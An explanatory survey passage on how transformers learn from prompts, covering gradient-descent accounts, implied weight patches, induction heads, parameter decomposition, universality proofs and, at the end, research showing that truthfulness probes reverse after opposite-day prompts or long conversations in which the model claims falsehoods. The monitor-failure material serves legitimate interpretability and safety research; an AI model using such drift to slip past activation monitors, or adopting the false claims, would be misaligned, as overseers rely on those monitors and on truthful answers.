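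To prepare for a second step, the layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting from each answer what a model with w = 1 would have predicted. The answers 2 and 4 become the errors 1 and 2. An identical second layer then adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, raising the prediction to 4.5. Gradient descent makes the same prediction after its second step, when w = 1.5. The implied weight goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, as it does in the one-weight learner, but here only the tokens have changed.

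This learner is easy to describe as a fixed recurrent system. The frozen weights contain the learning rule, including the learning rate, and the examples are the state. Gradient descent from zero depends on the examples only through two sums, Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Σ yᵢxᵢ. For inputs with ten components, these sums contain 65 different numbers. Those numbers can replace a prompt of any length, much as four counts replaced a history of bandit pulls. Linear attention can run as a recurrence that carries such a sum from token to token.

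### What training finds

Hand-written weights show only that a transformer could work this way. To test whether training leads to the same behaviour, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on fresh regression problems, each with ten examples of ten components. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer gave almost the same predictions as the hand-built one.

Different algorithms can agree on familiar problems, so the team also compared the weights. The trained matrices visibly matched the hand-built ones after rescaling to remove an arbitrary factor. A layer with the average of both sets of weights had the same error as either. When the team drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way. The team also applied each of these two layers repeatedly to its own output. Both soon diverged at full step size,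 but kept improving for 50 steps when each step was scaled by 0.75.

The shared failure on large inputs is the most informative of these results. Ten noise-free examples are enough to solve each problem exactly, and a method that did so would work at any input scale. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate overshoots when the inputs grow, for the same reason that the one-weight learner diverged at x = 3. The trained layer's errors grew as gradient descent's did.

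*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the match by proving that a single linear attention layer performs best on linear regression data when it implements one step of gradient descent. Training arrived at gradient descent because it is the best method this layer can implement, but larger models can implement others.

Deeper models, with two or five layers, made smaller errors than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fits a variant that von Oswald's team named GD++, in which each layer also replaces every input xⱼ with (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ, where X is the table of all example inputs and γ is a small constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, the layer multiplies the inputs by 0.6 in the first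 direction and 0.9 in the second. The sums become 1.44 and 0.81, which are closer together, so a single learning rate suits both directions better.

GD++ with a separate learning rate and γ for each of five layers matched the trained model almost perfectly on ordinary problems, but less well far outside the training range. However, rescaling now turned the trained weights into the hand-built ones only in some runs. The evidence for deeper models therefore comes mostly from comparing their behaviour with that of GD++, using ten fitted numbers.

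The match also weakens as the models become more like standard transformers. A single softmax layer could not reproduce a gradient step. Two attention heads (units that work side by side in one layer) can roughly cancel the error from softmax, but the match was still worse than with linear attention. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model apparently used its first layer to copy each answer next to its input, and the two layers together matched one gradient step.

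Von Oswald's team expected these findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. They nevertheless suggested that language models use similar mechanisms.

### Context as a change of weights

The second claim needs no regression, no linear attention and no training. It comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network, the MLP, which begins by multiplying the attention output by a matrix W. For a given query, let a be the attention output without the context and a′ the output with it. Everything after this multiplication depends on the attention output only through Wa′. If a changed matrix W + ΔW turned a into Wa′, the MLP's result would therefore be the same:

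(W + ΔW)a = Wa′, or ΔW a = W(a′ − a)

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², this matrix solves the equation whenever a is not zero:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, and its output depends only on the part of its input along a. Other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and suppose the context changes the attention output from a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 0.5). With the context, the block computes Wa′ = (1×1 + 2×0.5, 1×0.5) = (2, 0.5).

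For the other route, a′ − a is (0, 0.5), and W turns it into (1, 0.5). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and dividing by ‖a‖² = 1 gives ΔW, with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The patched matrix W + ΔW has rows (2, 2) and (0.5, 1). It also gives (2, 0.5) when applied to a = (1, 0) with no context.

Most blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the MLP and adds it to the result. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add a′ − a to the bias, the constant vector added at the end of the block. They call these changes implicit because the hardware never makes them, unlike the weight changes in online updating.

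### A different patch for every query

The formula for ΔW contains a and a′, which both depend on the query. Suppose a second query has the attention output b = (0, 1), and the same context moves it to (0.5, 1). The correct result is W(0.5, 1) = (2.5, 1). The first query's patch has no effect on b, because b is perpendicular to a, so the patched matrix gives (2, 1), the same as the original W. The second query needs its own patch, with the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0).

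Adding the two patches gives a matrix that works for both queries, but it can fail on a third. Suppose the third query's attention output is (1, 1) without the context and (1.5, 1) with it. The correct result is (3.5, 1), but the combined patch gives (4.5, 1.5). One matrix can work for every query only if W(a′ − a) is a single linear function of a, and there is no general reason for softmax attention to meet that condition.

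Linear attention comes closer. Dherin and colleagues show that everything the attention layer takes from the context fits in one fixed matrix, which the layer multiplies by the query vector. But the MLP receives the vector *a* instead of the query vector, so its patch still changes from query to query.

The identity therefore doesn't provide an updated model to inspect in place of the context. It doesn't help with prediction either, because computing ΔW requires a′, and you have to run the attention layer on the context to get a′. By then you could let the model finish its answer.

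The patch also doesn't show where in the model the learning happened. In the first example, the second column of ΔW could hold any numbers, because the second entry of a is zero. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that infinitely many updates give the same output, and that in theory a patch to the last layer alone could reproduce the whole effect of the context. They spread the change over all the layers to keep each patch small.

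### Testing and extending the identity

Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on regression. With the patches applied and the context removed, each block's output matched the original to about one part in a million. The theorem guarantees this agreement, so the check measures only rounding error.

An earlier version of the theorem covered only the last token and the first block, with a skip connection that differed from the usual one. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, removed these limits. Let f be everything that enters the MLP without the context, and g everything that enters it with the context. Then

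ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖²

Here f and g include the skip connection and layer normalisation, which adjusts the mean and spread of each vector. The formula holds for any token in any block, and Innocenti and Achour confirmed it on a five-layer regression transformer.

They also compared the patches with each other. Within a block, the patches for some tokens pointed in similar directions and others did not, and this pattern looked much the same in every block. But the last token's patches showed no consistent relation from one block to the next. One might expect such a relation if reading a prompt were a single training process running through the whole model.

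For a later block, Innocenti and Achour use "without context" to mean that the context is removed only from that block's attention, so the token's vector still carries what earlier blocks took from the prompt. The revised version of Dherin and colleagues' theorem patches the blocks in order, so that each receives the same vector as in the original run. The whole model then needs no context.

Goldwaser and colleagues extended this to real language models. The MLPs in Google's Gemma models have no biases, so they patched the two matrices that read the MLP's input and a vector that scales its output. Their prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they computed new patches to replace the prompt and the tokens generated so far. They report that the patched model, with no context, produced the same tokens as the original model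 with the full context.

One inspectable model could replace a prompt only if the same patch worked for many queries. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single patch to as many as 100 regression queries by minimising the squared error across all of them. As they added queries, the patch's performance on new queries approached its performance on the fitted ones.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried this on a Gemma model with one billion parameters. They ran it with and without an instruction on a set of example inputs, then fitted one patch per layer to make up the difference. These are its accuracies on new inputs:

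| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to fit the patch. The result for capitals is surprisingly poor, because the instruction adds no new facts and only specifies which fact to produce. On the invented pairs, accuracy fell much further when the questions were worded differently from those in the fitting set. The patched model can therefore replace the prompt only for a certain range of questions, and you have to test it to find the limits of that range. Mazzawi and colleagues measured the answers, so their results don't show whether the patched weights are any easier to interpret than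 the prompt was.

### An identity is not an algorithm

Dherin and colleagues note that their identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a transformer has before training. Even a transformer that ignores its examples has a ΔW for each query, so the existence of ΔW is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

Dherin and colleagues also show that the implied weights change, token by token, according to the formula for gradient descent. Any sequence of weights can be written that way, so this is not in itself a discovery about the algorithm. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −2. If we choose −5w as the loss for the first step and 7w for the second, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 makes exactly these moves, though the weight has not improved by any standard set beforehand. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark and say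 that the interesting part is what each step contains, which is the effect of one more token on the attention output.

Their comparison with real training is better evidence, because the results could have disagreed. They fine-tuned the W of a one-layer transformer, already trained on regression, by gradient descent on a prompt's examples, one at a time. They then compared the resulting weight changes with the implied ΔW for the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This supports the gradient-descent account for a small model trained on this same task, with two-component inputs.

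In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, each further example changed the implied weights less and less. With the recurrent layer, the changes never settled, and they offer this as the reason such networks are worse at in-context learning. The identity holds for both models, so it can't by itself explain why one learns better.

Even where gradient descent fits perfectly, it may not be the only correct description. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that a single layer starting from zero also performs kernel smoothing, which adds up the example answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. The two methods have the same formula in this case, so no experiment on such a layer can distinguish them. With more layers the methods differ, because gradient descent passes the remaining errors to the next layer and plain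 smoothing doesn't.

### Whether language models learn this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that the weights produced by ordinary training on text do this for any task. The regression experiments support only the weaker hypothesis, because their models trained entirely on prompts made of example pairs, whereas a language model trains on natural text and picks up in-context learning along the way.

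One weak objection to the hand-built weights is that they are too sparse. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, far more than in the real matrices. But von Oswald's team had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match. Rotating the keys and queries together leaves every match score unchanged and can make half of the entries non-zero.

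The constant η/N is a more serious difficulty, because a frozen layer can't adjust it to the number of examples in the prompt. If the constant is fixed at 0.1 and the prompt contains each of the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) four times, one step gives w = 4, twice the right value. Softmax attention largely avoids this because its weights always add up to one, but a softmax layer doesn't take an exact gradient step.

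Shen and colleagues also argue that the effect of example order rules out an exact equivalence with gradient descent on a whole batch. Batch gradient descent adds up the errors, so order makes no difference, but language models give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Updating on one example at a time does depend on order, so the team tested it on LLaMA-7B with eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The model's outputs varied more when it read the examples in a prompt than when it trained on them. In-context learning could still combine an approximate gradient step with other effects of position.

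The team then compared the two kinds of learning directly on four classification datasets. They took one to eight examples from each dataset and either put them in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, changing all its weights or just one value matrix. The prompted and fine-tuned models ranked the likely next tokens quite differently, and prompting was usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning all the weights gave 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

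These results show that prompting differs from ordinary fine-tuning. They count less against von Oswald's hypothesis, which involves a few gradient steps on a small model hidden in the activations, whereas Shen and colleagues trained the model's own weights for 200 passes over eight examples. They say they could not search every subset of weights that might contain such a hidden model. They also found that most pairs of fine-tuned models, saved at different stages or trained with different learning rates, had little overlap in their likely next tokens, so a low overlap with the prompted model is weak evidence against gradient descent.

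Dherin and colleagues answer the complaint about unrealistic assumptions, since their theorem covers softmax attention and prompts of any form. But it doesn't establish equivalence as Shen and colleagues define it, which requires a single set of updated weights, computed from the examples alone, that gives the right output for every query. The exact patches don't meet this requirement because they differ between queries, and the fitted patches meet it only approximately.

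Another way to test the stronger hypothesis is to put wrong answers in the prompt, since a model that fitted its examples by gradient descent should do badly if their labels were random. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did not dramatically reduce language models' performance, and Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do begin to learn from switched labels (both cited by Dherin and colleagues). Some models may therefore use the examples mainly to recognise a task they already know, while others also learn from the answers. Shen and colleagues accept that their hypothesis may be too strong, and that a version limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples would be more reasonable.

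## What the frozen weights of a language model reveal about what it will learn from a prompt

In the regression experiments, every prompt contained a linear rule, but a language model's prompt can contain almost anything, such as a glossary, worked examples or a computer program. With only the model's weights, you can sometimes find the mechanism by which it will learn from a prompt, but you can't find what it will learn. How much this limit matters depends on how freely a prompt can steer the model.

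Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a high standard for a language model, because those inputs include every prompt that anyone could write.

### Two heads that continue a repeated pattern

The induction head is the best-known example of a mechanism understood by reading a model's weights without running it. If "Mrs Okafor" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. It can do this even for words that never occurred together in training, so it is a simple case of in-context learning. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed the mechanism in small transformers with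 attention layers but no MLPs.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends to the preceding token and copies it into the current token's vector, so the vector for "Okafor" also records that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the later head's query matches this record, and the head copies "Okafor" from that position to the output.

To see this in the weights, call a head's four matrices Q, K, V and O. Q, K and V compute the query, key and value, and O turns the mixed values into a vector that the head adds to the token's own. For a current token with vector x and an earlier token with vector z, the match score is

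(Qx)·(Kz) = xᵀQᵀKz

and z contributes OVz to the output, scaled by the attention it gets. So QᵀK determines where the head attends, and OV determines what it moves. Two more matrices connect these products to words. E turns a token into its starting vector, and U turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. With subscript 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one, the products give two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

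matching table = EᵀQ₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁E

copying table = UO₂V₂E

An entry of the matching table gives the attention score between the current token and a position whose preceding token was a given word. An entry of the copying table shows how much attending to one word raises the score of another as the next token. If both tables have their large values on the diagonal, the later head attends to whatever followed the current word last time and predicts it again. To check that the earlier head attends to the preceding position, you can compute a similar product using the vectors that encode positions.

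In a simple example, the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C. The matching table has 4 everywhere on its diagonal, the copying table has 5, and both have zeros elsewhere. If the text is A B C A, the scores of the four positions for the last A are 0, 4, 0 and 0, because only B follows an A. Softmax turns these into attention of about 0.95 on B and 0.02 on each of the other positions, so B's score rises by about 4.7 and C's by about 0.1. If the text is A C B A, C's score rises by about 4.7 instead. The weights are the same in both cases, because they contain a rule that covers every pair of words, and the text supplies the particular pair.

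With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the copying tables by their eigenvalues. Mostly positive eigenvalues are evidence that a head copies.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers. The heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as the models become much better at using their context. In small attention-only models, Olsson's team also showed that removing the heads damages in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational. The team also had to identify the heads differently, by feeding the models a repeated sequence of random tokens and recording which heads attended to the right place. This method works well, but it requires running the model.

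Reading the weights alone didn't scale to large models for two reasons. First, a large model can have many layers between two heads, including MLPs, which no product of matrices can summarise. Second, heads are poor units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a single attention head, like a single neuron, can do several unrelated jobs.

### Breaking the matrices into smaller parts

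Parameter decomposition is meant to find better units within the weights. The current line of methods began with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that only a few are active on each example (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one pieces, like the patch ΔW in the regression work. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output.

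A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in more than one way. For example, the two-by-two matrix that leaves every vector unchanged can be split into pieces that pass the first and second coordinates, or into pieces that pass the two diagonal directions. If the model's activations always lie along one diagonal or the other, the diagonal split is the better description, because it needs one piece per input and the coordinate split needs two. But you can't know that without seeing the activations. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make the general point that the weights alone don't specify which components the model uses.

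In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first in this line of work to decompose a whole language model, a four-layer transformer they had trained themselves. Their method, VPD, trains a second network to estimate how much each piece matters at each token. Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. SPD tests this with random removals, and VPD also searches for the most damaging removals and trains against them.

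The result was 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 have any effect and about 205 are needed at a typical token. Many have recognisable functions. One piece in the second layer's query matrix responds to certain forms of "to be", and together with a piece of the key matrix it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emotions.

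The reconstruction is still rough. The model's average prediction error rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the important pieces remain, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. When a 20-step search chooses which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, the damage is moderate, but a 160-step search finds combinations whose removal wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. However, they used ordinary text to learn which pieces matter, and a strange prompt may depend on others.

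Cao and colleagues applied their method, ASPD, to much larger models by decomposing only one matrix in each. They train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's own output, and tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations. In a test on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge was given four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% of the time, which is chance, for VPD's.

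| Method | Largest model | What the method decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| APD (2025) | toy models | the whole network |
| SPD (2025) | GPT-2 small | one layer |
| VPD (2026) | 67 million parameters | all 24 attention and MLP matrices |
| ASPD (2026) | Qwen-3-8B, eight billion parameters | one attention matrix |

Bushnaq and colleagues note that earlier parameter decomposition had recovered induction heads from a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task. ASPD also found an induction component, in one head of a well-studied circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. To link two components, Cao and colleagues multiply two factors. The first is the overlap between the direction the earlier component writes and the direction the later one reads, which is a product of weights, as in the 2021 analysis. The second is how strongly the two components are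 active together, averaged over real text.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied two transformers whose weights are mostly zero. They had a language model briefly describe when removing a given weight changes the transformer's predictions, then tested the description on new text. The descriptions passed for between 12 and 31% of the weights, a larger share than in two ordinary transformers.

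All the recent methods therefore use the weights together with a sample of text, and describe how the model handles text of that kind. How far a prompt can move the model away from that behaviour is a separate question, and the theoretical results on it are rather extreme.

### When the prompt is the program

Petrov, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, prove that a recurrent network with one set of frozen weights can approximate every function in a broad class, given the right prompt for each. The weights are fixed before the function and the tolerance are chosen. Some prompt must then make the network's answers match the function within that tolerance for every query. Such weights exist for ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and several newer designs. The proof covers continuous functions on a bounded region, and functions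 from token sequences to token sequences.

A network with frozen weights can compute different functions if the prompt supplies a lookup table. For x² between 0 and 1, the prompt can divide the interval into 100 cells and list each cell with the square of its midpoint. The network stores the query, compares it with each cell as it reads the list, and keeps the value for the cell that contains the query. The answer is always within 0.01 of x². A different list gives a different function, but the update rule stays the same, so you can't tell from the rule whether the next prompt will list squares or cosines.

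In this construction, the query has to come before the prompt because a recurrent network's state has a fixed size. The network can't store an arbitrarily long table until a query arrives, but it can hold one query while it reads the table. The tables also get very large, since ten inputs with ten cells each require ten billion entries in the prompt.

Similar results exist for transformers, which keep the whole prompt in their cache. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an early construction was unrealistically large because it stored every possible function in the weights. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) uses a much smaller model. It proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if one can put freely chosen vectors, called a prefix, before the input.

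In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. The transformer runs the program by writing a record of what the machine does, token by token, and it works out the machine's current state from that record. In the terms of a fixed recurrent system, the transformer is F and the growing text is the state. The construction is fairly efficient, because the number of tokens the transformer needs is proportional to the number of steps a two-tape machine needs.

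Here is a program with three instructions:

0. Move one cell to the right.
1. If this cell holds 0, go to instruction 0.
2. Halt.

Qiu and colleagues encode each 0 of the input as 10 on the tape and each 1 as 11, followed by zeros. If the input is 1, the tape reads 1100…, the first move lands on a 1, and the program halts. If the input is 0, the tape reads 1000… and every later cell holds 0, so the program never halts and the transformer running it never stops generating.

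If a model is a universal interpreter, its weights determine how it executes programs, and the prompt determines which program it executes. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* extends this analogy by proving that one frozen transformer can combine the prompts for several simple subprograms into a more complex program.

### Questions with no general answer

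It's easy to see what the three-instruction program will do, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If such a method H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. When given its own text, D would then halt exactly if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

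Qiu and colleagues' transformer can run any program, and a program that never halts makes it generate forever. Therefore, no method can decide, for every prompt, whether this transformer will ever finish. The same is true of whether it will ever print a certain word, because a program can be written to print that word just before it halts. These limits hold even for someone who has every weight and the complete prompt.

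Some questions about such a transformer have easy but unhelpful answers. For every computable function, there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute it, so an auditor who asks whether any prompt could lead it to do something harmful can answer yes without inspecting it.

Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all prompts, but you can still prove what many individual prompts will do, as with the three instructions.

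### Special weights or special prompts

Real language models don't have the weights that these proofs construct. Petrov and colleagues say that some of their constructions are numerically unstable, so training is unlikely to produce them. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic. The precision their transformer needs grows slowly with the length of the computation, but real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

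Universality does not require special weights. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. They prove that, with probability one, prompts exist that make it approximate any function in a broad class. Each prompt vector represents one sample of the function. Hsu and Lai choose the vectors by solving linear equations, so that the attention scores match a bell curve around each sample point. The layer then performs kernel smoothing over the samples, as the single attention layer did in the regression experiments. For functions of bounded slope on a ten-dimensional domain, halving the bound on the squared error requires a prompt about 64 times as long.

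A random network's weights contain no information about any task, so everything the network does in this setting comes from the prompt. This makes it a very clear example of weights that reveal nothing about behaviour. But the prompt consists of vectors chosen freely to suit those particular weights. A user typing text can supply only token vectors, and Hsu and Lai's theorem doesn't cover prompts made from those.

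In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) similarly show that a random transformer can simulate any other transformer of a given shape. The program sits in the embedding matrix, E in the tables above. In a deployed model E is one of the frozen weights, so this result moves the program from some weights to others instead of into the prompt. The simulation also needs very wide vectors. Liu and colleagues prove that, if it works by matching attention patterns, the width must exceed H^(L/2) for H heads per layer and L layers. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 of each, that is about three million numbers per token, compared with the 768 it uses.

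These theorems don't cover a deployed model, which has trained weights and receives text. The theorem about text prompts requires specially built weights, and the theorems about random weights require input other than text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* called it unclear whether training on typical data produces universality, and none of the later results settles that. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that proving a suitable prefix exists doesn't show that training can find it.

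A weaker version of the argument does not depend on universality. A model that follows a wide range of instructions behaves differently under each, so predicting what it will do requires knowing which instructions it got. Even the induction head with three words is an example of this.

### A finite number of prompts

Undecidability also disappears once memory is bounded. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next token and can only use the last ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that window can hold 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different sequences. The next token depends only on the window, so after at most 10⁴⁷ steps the model has either stopped or returned to an earlier window, after which it will repeat itself forever. You could therefore decide whether it stops by running it for that many steps.

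Nobody could run a language model on every possible prompt. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a window of 512, which makes about 10²⁴⁰⁷ full-length prompts. Trying just the ten-token prompts would take about 3 × 10²¹ years at a billion billion prompts per second. And a model that can save files and read them later isn't limited to its window.

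You can't check every prompt individually, whether the set is infinite or only this large, so a claim about all prompts needs a proof or a mechanism that covers them together.

### Claims that hold for every prompt

Some claims of this kind follow from simple algebra. Suppose a first-layer attention head gives two words of a user's message 75% and 25% of its attention. If a prompt is added before the message, its tokens take some of the attention, perhaps 90%, leaving 7.5% and 2.5% for the two words. The ratio is still three to one, because softmax divides every score's exponential by the same total. As long as the extra text doesn't change how the head compares the words' positions, no prompt can alter that ratio in the first layer. The guarantee doesn't extend to later layers, where the words' own vectors already contain information from the prompt.

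The size of a recurrent network's state also limits what it can learn from a prompt. If the network reads the prompt before the query and has b bits of state, the prompt can leave it in at most 2ᵇ states. A prompt of any length can therefore select at most 2ᵇ ways of answering later queries, or 1,024 with ten bits. Depth is another limit. A standard attention-only transformer with one layer can't contain the two-head induction mechanism, because no earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Hahn that transformers can't compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) without writing out intermediate steps, which is why their own construction writes a record of them.

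Weights can also show that a mechanism is present, as they did for induction heads, and what it will do when its conditions hold, but whether those conditions hold depends on the context. For example, "Mrs" may have appeared earlier with two different surnames, or the prompt may include an instruction never to use surnames. Several mechanisms then influence the prediction of the next word, with strengths that depend on the activations. The model's internal representation of a word can also shift as the context grows, so a description of a component that was accurate at the start of a conversation may need rechecking later.

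## How a language model's internal representations change during a conversation

A language model holds what it has picked up from a conversation in its state, so reading its frozen weights won't reveal it. Researchers can inspect the state instead, often by looking for a pattern in the activations that goes with some property, such as whether a statement is true. They usually find the pattern using short prompts, and it may not mean the same thing fifty messages later, even though the weights never change.

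### Directions, probes and steering

For each token, a transformer's layers pass along a vector of activations, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The further a vector lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding property is present.

A probe measures how far. The usual kind multiplies the activation vector v by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

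p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the vector (1.5, 1) scores 2, a probability of 0.88, and (−0.5, 1) scores −2, a probability of 0.12.

Steering changes the activations instead of measuring them. While the model runs, a program replaces the activation vector v with v + m·d, where d is a direction and m is the strength. To get d, you can average the activations for examples with the property and subtract the average for examples without it. Adding d = (1, 0) to the vector (−0.5, 1) raises its score from −2 to 0. A higher score doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change, so you have to generate answers to check.

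A probe can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks worked poorly on long ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reported that text irrelevant to a sentence can still move the sentence's representation considerably along a truth direction.

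### A probe on opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks such a direction from the start of a conversation to its end. The researchers mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They prepared yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They gave the model each question, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations as the model read the answer, then fitted a probe on 90% of the questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

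They summarised the probe's performance as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the score for answer a to question q, before the conversion to a probability, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

with the sum taken over all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe mostly ranks wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

With only the question in the prompt, the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers on the held-out questions. The team then put a short exchange before each question, in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model goes on to claim, for instance, that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin between the probe's scores for right and wrong answers. Adding the example answers made the margin negative, meaning that wrong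 answers scored higher. A probe for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

The probe may never have tracked factuality. Developers train chat models to answer factually, so in an empty prompt the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, and a probe fitted on such prompts can't distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day questions included, still labelled by the real facts, and used this more robust version in their main tests on longer conversations.

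### Two conversations that reverse the reading

The team replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was part of a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At successive points, the team tested general science questions and questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

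The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. For the topic questions it fell below zero in both conversations, so the probe now ranked the wrong answers as more factual. Gemma's own answers changed along with it. These are the percentages it got right:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
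| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The right answers to the consciousness questions are debatable, and the team counts denying experience as factual. They included the chakras conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers, and the reversal in that conversation is complete.

The results for general questions are stable partly because of how the team chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe did best on held-out general questions, and they included these conversations in that comparison. Still, topic questions scored lower than general ones at every layer they examined, and the reversal was fairly consistent from about a third of the way through the model, where probes start to work. A different method, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistency between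 the two answers to each question, was less stable and often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general questions.

It made little difference who wrote the conversation. The margin reversed in a similar way when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding a final turn to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies, brought the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

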